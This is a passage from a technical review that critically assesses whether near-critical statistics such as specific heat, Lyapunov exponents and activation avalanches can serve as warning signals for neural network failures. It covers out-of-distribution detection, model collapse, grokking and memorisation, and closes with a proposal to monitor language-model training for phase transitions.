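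Specific heat also has a practical disadvantage, because it describes a set of inputs and cannot flag a single one. It should be compared with detectors that pool their scores over the same set. Suppose that the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 81.5%. Averaging the scores of ten independent images from the same source would raise the AUROC to about 99.8%, whereas estimating specific heat usually takes thousands of inputs. Pooling would also help an ordinary detector with real shifts that are subtler than those in the benchmark or affect only some of the inputs.

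An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, so some researchers try to predict errors directly. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor network that uses activations from several layers of an image classifier to detect patterns that accompany mistakes. The shifted inputs include rotated, translated and noisy images. The monitor has 1.3 million parameters, about 5% as many as ResNet-50. Its "spectral" features are frequencies, not eigenvalues. It also uses simple summaries of the activations, such as their mean and variance, which would be a useful baseline for any near-critical statistic.

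*A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a network's robustness by examining how each neuron's activations vary across classes. The framework is not intended to replace detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Similarly, a near-critical statistic might be more useful for occasionally checking a whole network than for flagging individual inputs.

### Learning 2,000 tasks in a row

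When a network keeps training, its activation statistics can change even if the inputs do not. Vock and Meisel tracked the Lyapunov exponent of networks as they learned 2,000 tasks one after another. In each task, the network learned to tell two ImageNet classes apart from images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, training for 250 passes through the task's images.

Under ordinary backpropagation, accuracy fell over the sequence of tasks and the exponent drifted well above zero. Researchers call this decline in accuracy "loss of plasticity". The network gets worse at learning new tasks, which is different from forgetting old ones.

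Vock and Meisel compared two remedies. Continual backpropagation, an existing algorithm, resets a small fraction of the units that contribute little to the next layer. It reduced the loss of accuracy, and resetting more units kept the exponent closer to zero. The criticality penalty, which pulls the exponent towards a chosen target, improved accuracy as much as continual backpropagation did, but a very strong penalty lowered accuracy slightly. The results from both methods fell on a single curve of accuracy against the exponent, and Vock and Meisel concluded that distance from criticality controls accuracy in both cases.

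The shared curve is good evidence that the exponent tracks the network's ability to learn in this setting, because the two methods work so differently. It is weaker evidence that zero is special, because simply limiting the networks' sensitivity might have helped as much, as in the MNIST experiment.

The exponent's usefulness as a warning signal also depends on whether it changes before accuracy falls. The experiment shows that the two change together over many tasks, but not that the exponent changes first. If it doesn't, measuring accuracy on the latest task would be easier, since every task comes with labels.

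### Training on generated images

In a second experiment, the exponent approached zero before the network failed. Vock and Meisel used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from the list. Feeding random lists into its second half, the decoder, produces new images. The first autoencoder was trained on MNIST digits, with 20 numbers per image. Each later one was trained only on images generated by the previous one, for 40 generations. A decline in quality under this kind of retraining is called model collapse.

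The exponents started slightly above zero and moved closer to it around generations 15 to 25. Near generation 25 they abruptly became negative, and the generated images lost almost all their variety. After 40 generations, a classifier trained on the autoencoder's output identified only 10% of the digits, no better than chance. With the criticality penalty, the exponents stayed near zero and the classifier identified 94.7% of them.

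Closeness to the critical value is therefore not a reliable measure of a network's health. A monitor that rated networks as healthier when their exponents were nearer to zero would have given its best readings shortly before the collapse, when image quality was already declining. Around generation 20, it would also have given similar readings for the networks with and without the penalty, although only those with the penalty kept working.

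The exponent rose as networks lost the ability to learn new tasks, but fell as the autoencoder's images lost their variety. An alarm would therefore need to record the exponent's sign and history, and compare them with those of healthy networks trained in the same way.

The fall through zero has an ordinary explanation. As the images become more alike, the decoder's output depends less on the numbers it receives, so a small change to those numbers has less effect. Once every image is the same, it has none. A strongly negative exponent is therefore almost another description of the collapse, and an exponent that goes from positive to negative has to pass close to zero. The penalty may work just by forcing the decoder to keep responding to its input. Measuring the variety of the generated images would be a simpler check, so the exponent would be worth computing only if it revealed the collapse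 earlier.

The experiment is also a severe version of retraining on generated data, because the original digits disappear after the first generation, so it does not show how the exponent would behave in a system that kept some real data. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) proves that, for a certain class of self-training processes, collapse is a first-order transition, which is abrupt. Early warning signs that depend on a gradual approach to a continuous transition may not appear before it.

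### Disturbing and damaging GPT-2

Tests on language models have used different statistics. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2-medium, an older language model with 345 million parameters and 24 layers. They compared five conditions, with 15 generated texts of 256 tokens in each:

- **Reasoning:** prompts asked for proofs, plans or solutions to puzzles.
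- **Repetition:** prompts asked the model to repeat a word or phrase.
- **Noisy sampling:** the model received the reasoning prompts but chose its tokens much more randomly.
- **Pruned heads:** the researchers removed 12 of the 16 attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, from each of the last four layers.
- **Noisy weights:** they added random noise to the weights of those four layers.

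They recorded 128 activation values at each token and treated them like signals from scalp electrodes. Their index combines two measures of how these signals vary over a text. The first, the Hurst exponent, describes how fluctuations grow with the length of the stretch examined. A value of 0.5 indicates no lasting correlation, and higher values indicate that high or low activity tends to persist. The second, metastability, is how much the signals' synchrony varies over time. The index rises with metastability and as the Hurst exponent approaches 0.7, a value typical of recordings from people who are awake.

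| Condition | Hurst exponent | Metastability | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 |
| Noisy sampling | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 |
| Pruned heads | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 |
| Noisy weights | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 |

Only the noisy-sampling condition still differed significantly from the reasoning condition after correction for multiple comparisons. The index did not reliably distinguish the intact model from either damaged one. The statistics also seem to contain an error. The averages and standard errors imply a t-value of about 7.9 for reasoning against repetition, but Ugail and Howard report 2.48 and no significant difference after correction.

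The experiment is a poor test of damage. The researchers damaged the last four layers but recorded from much earlier ones, which run before the damaged layers. If the damaged and intact models had read the same text, these recordings would have been identical. The damage could affect them only by changing which tokens the model generated, and Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the effects are indirect. In recordings from only the two earliest measured layers, the index was higher with pruned heads (0.444) than in the intact model (0.196).

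Noisy sampling also changes the text, so the one reliable result may reflect the words the model processed rather than the state of the network. Ugail and Howard did not test whether the index predicts answer quality.

None of this is a thermodynamic test, because the study did not count states, compute an entropy curve or measure how specific heat changes with the number of units. Its sampling temperature, 2.5 in the noisy condition, controls how randomly the language model picks the next token and is not the temperature T of a fitted model.

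A better test would use a series of models with known amounts of damage. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) provides a suitable design, although it does not study criticality. The researchers made 12 damaged versions of the smallest GPT-2 by removing 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. They chose the parts to remove either at random or by the size of their weights, and did not retrain the models. An experimenter could give the original and all 12 versions the same texts, record activations from layers after the damage, and check whether specific heat tracks the loss of accuracy better than mean activity and average correlation do.

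## Memorisation and delayed generalisation

A network can fail on new inputs because it has fitted its training examples without learning the rule behind them. Researchers use "memorisation" for several versions of this problem, and each would require a different test of a near-critical signature.

During overfitting, accuracy on the training examples keeps improving while accuracy on new ones stalls or falls. Overfitting is a property of the whole network, so a single number such as specific heat could in principle track it. To do so, it would have to differ between networks that fit their training data equally well but perform differently on test data.

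A network can also memorise individual examples, for instance by completing a passage from its training data word for word. *APEX* (2026) describes a standard memorisation score for classifiers, which compares how often a network labels an example correctly when that example is in the training set and when it is not. The score tends to be highest for unusual examples, so a network can memorise a few of them and still do well on new data. A useful signature of this kind of memorisation would need a separate value for each example, which specific heat and spectral quality scores do not provide.

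In grokking, or delayed generalisation, a network fits its training data perfectly while its test accuracy stays low, and much later the test accuracy rises abruptly. A warning signal for grokking would have to change before test accuracy does and behave differently in runs that never generalise.

*Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* connects overfitting with criticality at the start of training. In its networks, each unit is randomly assigned either tanh, an activation function that makes signals fade with depth, or Swish, which makes them grow. At the critical mixture, about 83% Swish, signals keep a constant strength. The researchers trained such networks on images of clothing after randomly reassigning half of the training labels. All the networks eventually learned the wrong labels, but those near the critical mixture reached their best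 test accuracy sooner than the mostly Swish networks and kept it for longer than the mostly tanh ones. The researchers attribute this resistance to overfitting largely to the mixture itself, arguing that units that respond differently are harder to coordinate. The experiment changed the mixture and the distance from criticality together, so it cannot separate their effects.

### When grokking happens

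Any early warning of grokking has to be compared with what the training settings already predict. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small fully connected networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The experiment covered 384 combinations of task, network width, learning rate, share of the data used for training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps. The delay between reaching 99% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000.

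The number of steps before generalisation was roughly proportional to

width^(−0.27) × data share^(−2.04) × learning rate^(−0.50) × weight decay^(−0.64).

Doubling the training data therefore cut the time by about three-quarters, while doubling the width cut it by only 17%. The formula explains 73% of the variance in the logarithm of the time.

Kataria also proposes a sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1.0, below which the network memorises without generalising. Nearly all runs above the boundary generalised, but at least 105 of the 164 completed runs below it must have generalised too, since only 192 runs lay at or above it. Low weight decay makes grokking slower and less certain, but doesn't rule it out.

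The overall size of the weights is another simple indicator. Kataria tracked it in 20 runs, 14 of which had a substantial delay between memorisation and generalisation. In all 14, the weights shrank during the delay, to a median of 42% of their earlier size. The speed of this fall predicted when a network would generalise, but the size at memorisation did not. All the runs eventually generalised, so it is unclear whether the weights shrink in the same way in runs that never do.

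### Avalanches in the gradient

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, looked for a critical point in the gradient instead of the activations. The gradient has one value per parameter, which gives the rate at which the error changes as that parameter changes. Wang's method turns a snapshot of the gradient into an avalanche, following a model of earthquakes:

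1. Place all N parameters on a random graph in which each has about four neighbours. The graph has nothing to do with how the network itself is connected.
2. Set a threshold so that the largest 10% of gradient values, ignoring sign, lie above it.
3. Let each parameter above the threshold keep 70% of its value and share the other 30% equally among its neighbours.
4. Repeat the sharing until no parameter exceeds the threshold, or for at most 20 rounds.

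The avalanche's size is the total number of times a parameter was above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.65, and a parameter with a value of 1.0 has three neighbours with values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. After one round, the parameter has a value of 0.7 and its neighbours have values of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. One parameter was above the threshold at the start and two are above it now, so the size so far is three.

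Wang repeated this for networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters, with six random seeds each. The networks learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Wang then used finite-size scaling, fitting the rule that the largest avalanche grows as N to the power D, where D is what Wang calls the effective dimension. D was about 0.90 before the networks learned XOR and about 1.20 afterwards.

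XOR has only four possible inputs, and Wang used all four for both training and testing. The networks therefore showed abrupt learning, not delayed generalisation. Some learned the function as early as epoch 12 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). With a snapshot every ten epochs, those runs contribute very little data from before the transition.

A more basic problem is that the method almost forces D to be close to 1. A tenth of the parameters start above the threshold, so an avalanche has at least N/10 events. It has at most 20N, because there are at most 20 rounds. The number of events per parameter therefore stays between 0.1 and 20 at every network size, so D has to approach 1 in very large networks. Between the smallest and largest networks, D values of 0.90 and 1.20 correspond to a 27% fall and a 90% rise in avalanche size per parameter, which both fit within these limits.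 The difference may be real, but it is weak evidence of a phase transition, which concerns the limit of large N.

The bounds also explain the result of Wang's main control. When independent random numbers replaced the gradient, D was 0.99 on all five kinds of graph tested. Wang takes this as evidence that D reflects correlations in the gradient rather than the choice of graph.

Two weeks later, Wang applied the method to true grokking in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026). Wang trained transformers to add two numbers modulo 59 on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs and tested them on the rest. D again crossed 1 around the transition, but in the opposite direction.

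| | XOR | Addition modulo 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Fully connected | Transformer |
| Parameters | 81 to 2,001 | 6,635 to 115,003 |
| Separate test set | No | Yes |
| D before the transition | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 1.12 ± 0.02 |
| D after the transition | 1.20 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |

D moves in opposite directions in the two tasks, which Wang interprets as a sign that both systems are drawn towards a shared critical point at D = 1. This makes D difficult to use as a warning signal, because a value below 1 goes with failure in one task and success in the other.

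The transformer study found a similar crossing for addition modulo 47, which it included as a further control. In the XOR study, the redistributed gradients had fed back into training and changed the direction of each update by about 30 degrees. To address this, another control computed the avalanches on copies instead, which changed D by up to 0.11 for XOR and 0.14 for addition near the transition. The 0.14 change is larger than the distance of either addition value from 1.

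In transformers that never generalised, D stayed above 1. At epoch 100 it was about 1.75, compared with about 1.02 in transformers that did generalise. Wang proposes D as an early warning with a lead of 100 to 200 epochs. But D comes from a fit across networks of several sizes, so it can't be calculated for a single training run. D's crossing of 1 also appears only after each run's timeline is aligned to the moment it generalised, which nobody knows in advance. Some runs generalised as early as epoch 29, so the comparison at epoch 100 may include networks that had already generalised.

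These are statistics of gradients during training, so a user who has only a finished network's activations cannot compute them. With the weights and labelled data as well, the user could compute one gradient for one network, but not D.

### Avalanches in recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and carries a hidden state forward, so its activations form a time series much like a neural recording. This makes avalanches easier to define than in feed-forward networks, where researchers have treated layers as time steps. In *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ren and Feng (2026) trained LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used nine network sizes, from 8 to 128 hidden units, with 28 random seeds each, and excluded up to four networks per size for faulty behaviour.

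They counted a unit as active when it differed from its average over the review by more than a threshold, such as 1.5 standard deviations. An avalanche was a run of tokens that each had at least one active unit, and its size was the total number of activations in the run.

In the 8-unit networks, avalanche sizes fell off exponentially early in training. At epoch 30, close to when most networks had their lowest test loss, the sizes followed a power law with an exponential cutoff. Networks with 16 or more units did not follow a power law at either stage. Ren and Feng estimated the branching ratio from how quickly activity lost its correlation with earlier activity. It was close to 0.9 in the smallest networks and lower in larger ones, which they describe as subcritical.

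Most networks reached a test accuracy of about 87%, so the larger ones were not worse at the task. A diagnostic that treated subcritical avalanches as a sign of poor generalisation would have flagged every network size except the smallest.

Part of the difference between sizes may arise because an avalanche is defined to end only when every unit is quiet. If the units were independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations would leave all 8 units quiet at 32% of tokens. All 128 units would be quiet at about one token in 100 million, so a single avalanche would usually fill the whole review. Real hidden units are correlated, which makes silence more common, but the same threshold is still not equivalent across sizes. The branching ratio is less affected by this problem, because Ren and Feng found the same trend using the units' continuous values without a threshold.

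The fitted exponent also changed substantially as the threshold rose from 1 to 2 standard deviations. In the same example of eight independent units, that change raises the share of silent tokens from 5% to 69%, which breaks long avalanches into short ones. A simple critical branching process would have an exponent of 3/2 at every threshold. A universal cutoff, such as "an exponent above 2 is dangerous", therefore cannot work for these networks, because changing the threshold could move a network across it. A usable limit would have to come from healthy networks of the same design and size, measured on similar texts with the same threshold.

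Ren and Feng suggest that each review has its own branching ratio and that combining many subcritical processes produces the power law, provided that some ratios are close to 1. Under this explanation, a network need not be critical on every input. The review acts as a latent variable, as in the ordinary explanations for Zipf's law.

In their most promising result for detecting overfitting, the branching ratio of small networks rose during training and peaked near the epoch with the lowest test loss. If the ratio reliably fell once overfitting began, it could help researchers decide when to stop training without needing labelled test data, but they did not test this use.

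### Predicting which examples a network will memorise

Direct predictors of memorisation already work well, and some don't require training the target model. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned language models on a million sequences at a time. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly, and excluded sequences that the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

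The classifier is trained on one fine-tuning run and then predicts the outcome of others. It uses three kinds of measurement made before fine-tuning: how far a standard program can compress the text, how well the model already predicts it (the loss), and how the loss changes as the model's weights change (the gradient). The gradient measurements include how much the loss on a sequence falls after one training step on it. The table gives AUROC values for Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The final column is from a separate run on new data and shows how many of the memorised sequences were among the 1% that the classifier ranked as most likely to be memorised.

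| Data | Share memorised | Compression | Loss | Gradient | All | Found in top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.015% | 0.615 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 94.6% |
| Books | 0.053% | 0.603 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 97.9% |
| Mathematics | 0.31% | 0.738 | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.983 | 73.5% |
| Code | 2.56% | 0.633 | 0.897 | 0.932 | 0.944 | 32.8% |
| Chat logs | 4.09% | 0.777 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.900 | 7.2% |
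| Email | 4.59% | 0.657 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.985 | not tested |

The low figures for code and chat logs are partly unavoidable, because if 4% of sequences are memorised, the top 1% can contain at most a quarter of them. The classifier also transferred between model families, with an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.964 within a family.

Borkar and colleagues then removed the riskiest 10% of sequences before fine-tuning another model. Memorisation fell to zero on web text and books, and from 3.72% to 1.87% on code. Removing a random 10% instead reduced memorisation on code only to 3.65%.

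Among sequences that were about equally easy for the model to learn, the memorised ones usually shared far more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data. A statistic of the original model's activations on one sequence cannot measure how often that sequence's phrases recur elsewhere in the data, so a near-critical signature would also have to be compared with simple counts of repetition.

During pretraining, the loss is again a strong predictor of memorisation. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied 128 sequences, half of which the finished model had reportedly memorised. At step 10,000 of Pythia-1B's training, the loss alone identified the memorised sequences with 84.4% accuracy. Adding measures of how training updates affect each sequence, such as whether they push the model towards or away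 from it, raised this to 90.6%, or eight more sequences classified correctly. The gain was larger in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, from 77.3% to 88.3%.

Other methods also use only activations, so they are the closest alternatives to a near-critical signature. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports linear classifiers that separated memorised sequences from others with an AUROC of 0.81 in a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.93 in a 1-billion-parameter model. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), similar classifiers recognised memorised sequences that were not in the classifiers' training data, in models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Both methods must be trained on known examples of memorised text.

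A score based on thermodynamics detects memorised images in image generators about as well as existing detectors do. Diffusion models create an image by gradually removing noise. If a model has memorised its training images, it pulls each noisy image towards a particular one, and the pull grows without limit as the noise disappears. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) relates the average squared strength of this pull to the rate at which free energy changes. On Stable Diffusion, a score based on this statistic separated memorised from other images with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.972 and 0.970 for two existing detectors. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new score detected 90.5% of memorised images and the better existing detector detected 90.9%.

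The unlimited pull arises because a training set consists of separate points, not because many units act together, so it is not a near-critical signature in the sense used for the retina. The method also involves no entropy curve or specific heat. None of these memorisation studies compared its predictors with a near-critical statistic of a layer's activations.

The natural candidate for such a comparison is the energy of each example's state under a fitted model, since it gives one value per example. Whether memorised examples should have higher or lower energy is unclear. The memorisation score for classifiers is highest for unusual examples, which would probably have rare, high-energy states. But the text that language models memorise during fine-tuning tends to be repetitive and easy to predict, which suggests common, low-energy states.

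## Where the comparison with living tissue fails

The idea that near-critical statistics could indicate a network's health comes from brain research, where the evidence is mixed. Most of this evidence concerns dynamics, such as avalanches and branching ratios, rather than entropy curves. In people with epilepsy, *Critical dynamics predicts cognitive performance and provides a common framework* (2025) found that closeness to criticality was the strongest predictor of cognitive performance. *Emergent critical oscillations in motor cortex of Parkinson’s patients* lists studies that found departures from criticality in Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia, depression and epilepsy. According to WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, the neuroscientists Hengen and Shew consider criticality the brain's optimal computational state.

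But healthy brains also seem to leave the near-critical state. The Parkinson's paper also cites evidence that sustained, focused attention moves the brain away from criticality. *Inhibitory Decay and Supercritical Brain Dynamics During Sleep Deprivation* (2026) followed people through 36 hours without sleep, and their brain activity drifted from near-critical towards supercritical. The drift tracked how sleepy they felt but was largely unrelated to their lapses in a vigilance test, which a warning signal would have to predict. Conversely, *Investigating structural and functional aspects of the brain's criticality in stroke* raises the possibility that a brain stays critical even after a serious injury.

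Closeness to criticality in a fitted model is an even weaker guide, because very different populations can be almost equally close. In Carcamo and Lynn's model, the critical line lies where the bias h is zero. Suppose there are two populations of 1,000 units, one whose units are active 20% of the time with an average correlation of 0.05, and another whose units are active 10% of the time with an average correlation of 0.2. Their formula gives biases of −0.0031 and −0.0021 respectively. Without correlations, the biases would be −0.69 and −1.10. A monitor that measured only distance from the critical line would barely distinguish the two populations.

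### Interacting cells and shared inputs

Cells in living tissue influence one another. Tkačik and colleagues cite experiments in which electrically triggered spikes in retinal ganglion cells changed how other ganglion cells responded to light. In the cortex, signals also travel back and forth over time, on top of noise and spontaneous activity. The units in an ordinary feed-forward layer send no signals to one another, so their correlations come from shared inputs and similar weights. (Some normalisation steps do couple the units, by dividing each one by a quantity that depends on all of them.)

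This difference breaks the usual link between large fluctuations and high sensitivity. In Carcamo and Lynn's model, a small change in h pushes every neuron towards activity or silence, and the mean activity m responds at the rate

dm/dh = χ,

where χ is N times the variance of the population's average activity. For 1,000 units with an average correlation of 0.05, χ is 51 times larger than for independent units. If the correlation came from interactions of the kind the model assumes, a small push on every unit would therefore have 51 times the effect. In a feed-forward layer, the equivalent push is a slight increase in every unit's bias. Each unit responds separately, and the correlation adds nothing. The fitted model would predict a sensitivity that the layer does not have.

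A change in one layer can still grow in later layers, but detecting that growth requires measurements across layers, such as the Lyapunov exponent. Recurrent networks, like those Ren and Feng studied, are closer to tissue because their units influence one another from one token to the next. A language model's output also becomes part of its input as it generates text, so a small change can feed back into later computation.

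Tissue and feed-forward networks also differ in how much they depend on input. *Self-organized criticality as a fundamental property of neural systems* notes that most studies of self-organized criticality have examined systems without input, and predicts that strong input will make its hallmarks disappear. The definition of the system then has to include a statistical model of the inputs. A feed-forward classifier is an extreme case, because all of its variation comes from the inputs.

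Rescaling a network's inputs could also change its distance from criticality, even if its weights stay the same. When Ghavasieh and colleagues increased the input strength of their untrained networks from 0.1 to 1.7, the peak in susceptibility became lower and moved to a larger weight variance. Standard preprocessing gives inputs a strength of about 1, which is enough to move a network away from the exact critical point and into a state they call quasi-critical.

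### Regulation and its absence

Living tissue regulates itself. In nine-day recordings from the visual cortex of freely moving rats, activity normally stayed near criticality in both light and darkness. Visual deprivation severely disrupted this state, which then returned over 48 hours. *Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity* (2025) suggests that sleep restores criticality in the brain, because in its simulations external stimuli disrupted criticality and spontaneous activity restored it.

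If living tissue normally returns to criticality, a lasting departure suggests that its regulation has gone wrong, whether or not criticality itself helps the tissue to compute. A fever is informative for the same reason, because the body normally holds its temperature steady. A deployed network with fixed weights has no regulation that would return it to criticality, so a change in its statistics is not in itself a sign of harm.

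Training does not necessarily keep a network near a critical point either. Ghavasieh and colleagues argue that tasks introduce characteristic scales, whereas fluctuations at a critical point have no typical size. A digit classifier, for example, must respond to differences as large as those between a 4 and a 9 and ignore much smaller ones. If they are right, healthy trained networks may usually lie away from criticality, and distance from it is not a sign of a problem. They also point to research on critical subspaces, in which only some directions of activity are critical. A statistic for a whole layer could miss those directions.

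Vock and Meisel used their local rule to give artificial networks a form of self-regulation, but stronger regulation lowered accuracy. They note that living networks also combine several kinds of plasticity, which together must maintain function and stability. They suggest that the rule may need a signal about task performance.

### Rotating the coordinates

A neuron is a physical object that sends spikes to other cells, whereas the coordinates of an artificial layer can be partly a matter of convention. Suppose a layer has two units and receives four equally common inputs. The table shows the activations before and after a 45-degree rotation. A unit counts as active if its value is above zero.

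| Input | Original activations | Original state | Rotated activations | Rotated state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 11 | (0.71, 2.12) | 11 |
| B | (2, −1) | 10 | (2.12, 0.71) | 11 |
| C | (−2, 1) | 01 | (−2.12, −0.71) | 00 |
| D | (−2, −1) | 00 | (−0.71, −2.12) | 00 |

The rotation reduces four states to two, lowers their entropy from 2 bits to 1, and raises the correlation between the binary units from 0 to 1. The original activations have variances of 4 and 1 and no covariance, so the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 4 and 1. After the rotation, both variances are 2.5 and the covariance is 1.5, so the eigenvalues are 2.5 + 1.5 and 2.5 − 1.5, which are again 4 and 1.

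If the next operation is linear, its weights can absorb the rotation. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, illustrate this with a two-layer linear network, W₂W₁x. Rotating the hidden layer by a matrix O and adjusting the next weights to match gives

W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x,

so the output is the same for every input. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same principle in transformers. A common normalisation step divides the activations by their overall length, which a rotation does not change, so the surrounding weights can absorb a rotation of the residual stream.

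Two language models can therefore give identical answers to every prompt but have different entropy curves in the residual stream. Because they compute the same function, they are equally robust and generalise equally well, so the difference between their curves is not evidence about either property.

This argument does not apply where an activation function acts on each unit separately. Brown and colleagues rotated the layers of a small image classifier just before their activation functions, froze the rotated layers and retrained the rest. The error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random weights. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) says that layers with this kind of activation function have a privileged basis, meaning their architecture makes the individual coordinates special. Its examples include the hidden units in a transformer's feed-forward blocks.

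In a ReLU layer, the eigenvalues of the activation covariance can change even when the network's output does not. For example, doubling one unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights alters the eigenvalues but leaves the output and the units' on-off states unchanged.

Even in the residual stream, the coordinates are not completely arbitrary. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that a privileged basis emerges in practice and cites work attributing it to Adam, a common training algorithm whose updates depend on the choice of coordinates. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues matched each unit in one language model with its most strongly correlated unit in another, then tested the matches on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation,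 a small gap that appeared in all 12 pairs of models.

A useful control is to recompute the binary statistics after several random rotations. If the statistics change substantially, they depend on the choice of coordinates as well as on what the network computes. Comparisons between training runs need particular care. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If so, two runs could have different entropy curves mainly because their coordinates differ.

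### Experiments that are easier in artificial networks

In other ways, artificial networks are much better experimental subjects than tissue. An experimenter can record every unit, repeat an input exactly and change any weight. Tkačik and colleagues could change the strength of correlations only in their fitted model.

An experimenter could train copies of an artificial network that differ in correlation but have the same mean activity, then expose them all to the same adversarial attacks. This would test whether correlation affects robustness or merely accompanies it. Rotating the residual stream is another test that nobody can perform on a brain. It changes the binary statistics but keeps the network's behaviour exactly the same.

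### When sensitivity helps and when it harms

Even a reliable measure of closeness to criticality would not show whether a network was healthy, because a system near a critical point can respond strongly to small changes, and this sensitivity may help or harm it.

Gautam, Hoang and colleagues (2015), in *Maximizing Sensory Dynamic Range by Tuning the Cortical State to Criticality*, recorded how the cortex of anaesthetised rats responded to whisker stimulation as its activity varied from weakly correlated with small fluctuations to strongly correlated with large ones. They also changed the cortex's state directly by altering inhibition between neurons. Dynamic range, the span of stimulus strengths that the cortex can distinguish, was greatest near criticality.

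In an artificial network, high sensitivity could be a fault. A network that reads X-rays should respond to a faint shadow from a tumour but ignore an equally faint smudge on the detector. A network that was more sensitive to all small changes would amplify both. The Lyapunov exponent does not distinguish between them, and specific heat does not measure the response to input changes.

Low sensitivity is just as ambiguous. A network may have learned to ignore noise, or it may have stopped responding to useful differences, as Vock and Meisel's autoencoder did after its exponent passed through zero. The right level of sensitivity can also depend on the task, as in the turtle experiment. Anyone proposing a warning signal must therefore specify which direction of change is harmful, and for which task.

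### A proposal to monitor language models

The critical brain hypothesis, the idea that healthy brains operate near a critical point, has inspired a proposal for making language models safer. The proposal's supporters treat training as a series of phase transitions. They see similarities to critical systems in abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, in grokking, and in how a few training updates or a single prompt can make a helpful assistant behave harmfully.

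If models are easiest to influence near a transition, developers could look for transitions and concentrate alignment training there. Possible signs include changes in the curvature of the training error and a distribution of gradients that is no longer bell-shaped. Once the model met certain safety requirements, developers would use regularisation, such as a penalty during training, to move it away from criticality. Supporters of this approach recognise that a little alignment training might have a large effect near a transition, but so might a badly specified goal.

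One proposed test is whether the correlation length of a model's representations grows with depth. Long-range correlations alone would be weak evidence, because theory predicts that correlations between inputs can persist through any number of layers in untrained networks at the edge of chaos, many of which train poorly.

The supporters also predict that bursts of large activations will follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.5 just before a new ability appears. But some untrained networks already have an avalanche-size exponent of about 1.5, so the timing of a change in the exponent would be more informative than its value.

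The most useful of the three proposed tests compares fine-tuning at different times, because it directly measures whether criticality matters for behaviour. Supporters predict that models inside a critical window will need 10 to 100 times less reward signal (feedback on how good a model's answers are) to reach a given level of alignment. They expect the same intervention after training has settled to leave models more brittle on unfamiliar inputs.

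Supporters of criticality metrics accept that apparent power laws may be artefacts of finite size or unmodelled differences within the data, and that many claims of criticality in biology have been premature. They also consider it reasonable to object that brains and language models compute very differently. They still argue that the metrics are worth using. If some of the transitions are real, ignoring them wastes an opportunity to improve safety, and if none are, supporters expect the metrics to add only harmless regularisation and some extra checks.

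This is a good reason to record the metrics during training, which takes little extra work if developers already collect similar measurements. It is a weaker reason to change training in response to them, because interventions based on criticality can lower accuracy, as Vock and Meisel's local rule did.

False reassurance could do more harm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 versions of a model are unsafe, and that a safety test catches 80% of the unsafe ones. If developers test every version, 10 unsafe ones get through. Suppose they instead skip the test for versions that score well on a criticality metric, but the metric is unrelated to safety and gives half of the versions a good score. On average, 25 unsafe versions would skip the test and 5 of the other 25 would pass it, so 30 would get through. If the developers tested every version and used the metric only to select some for further examination,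 a useless metric would waste time but would not let any more unsafe versions through.

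## Testing a diagnostic as a warning signal

A near-critical statistic is worth monitoring only if it predicts failures that simpler measurements miss. To show that it does, researchers have to specify the outcome, the measurement and the expected result in advance, because the statistic can be computed in so many ways that some version of it will correlate with almost any outcome.

### Choices to make before seeing the results

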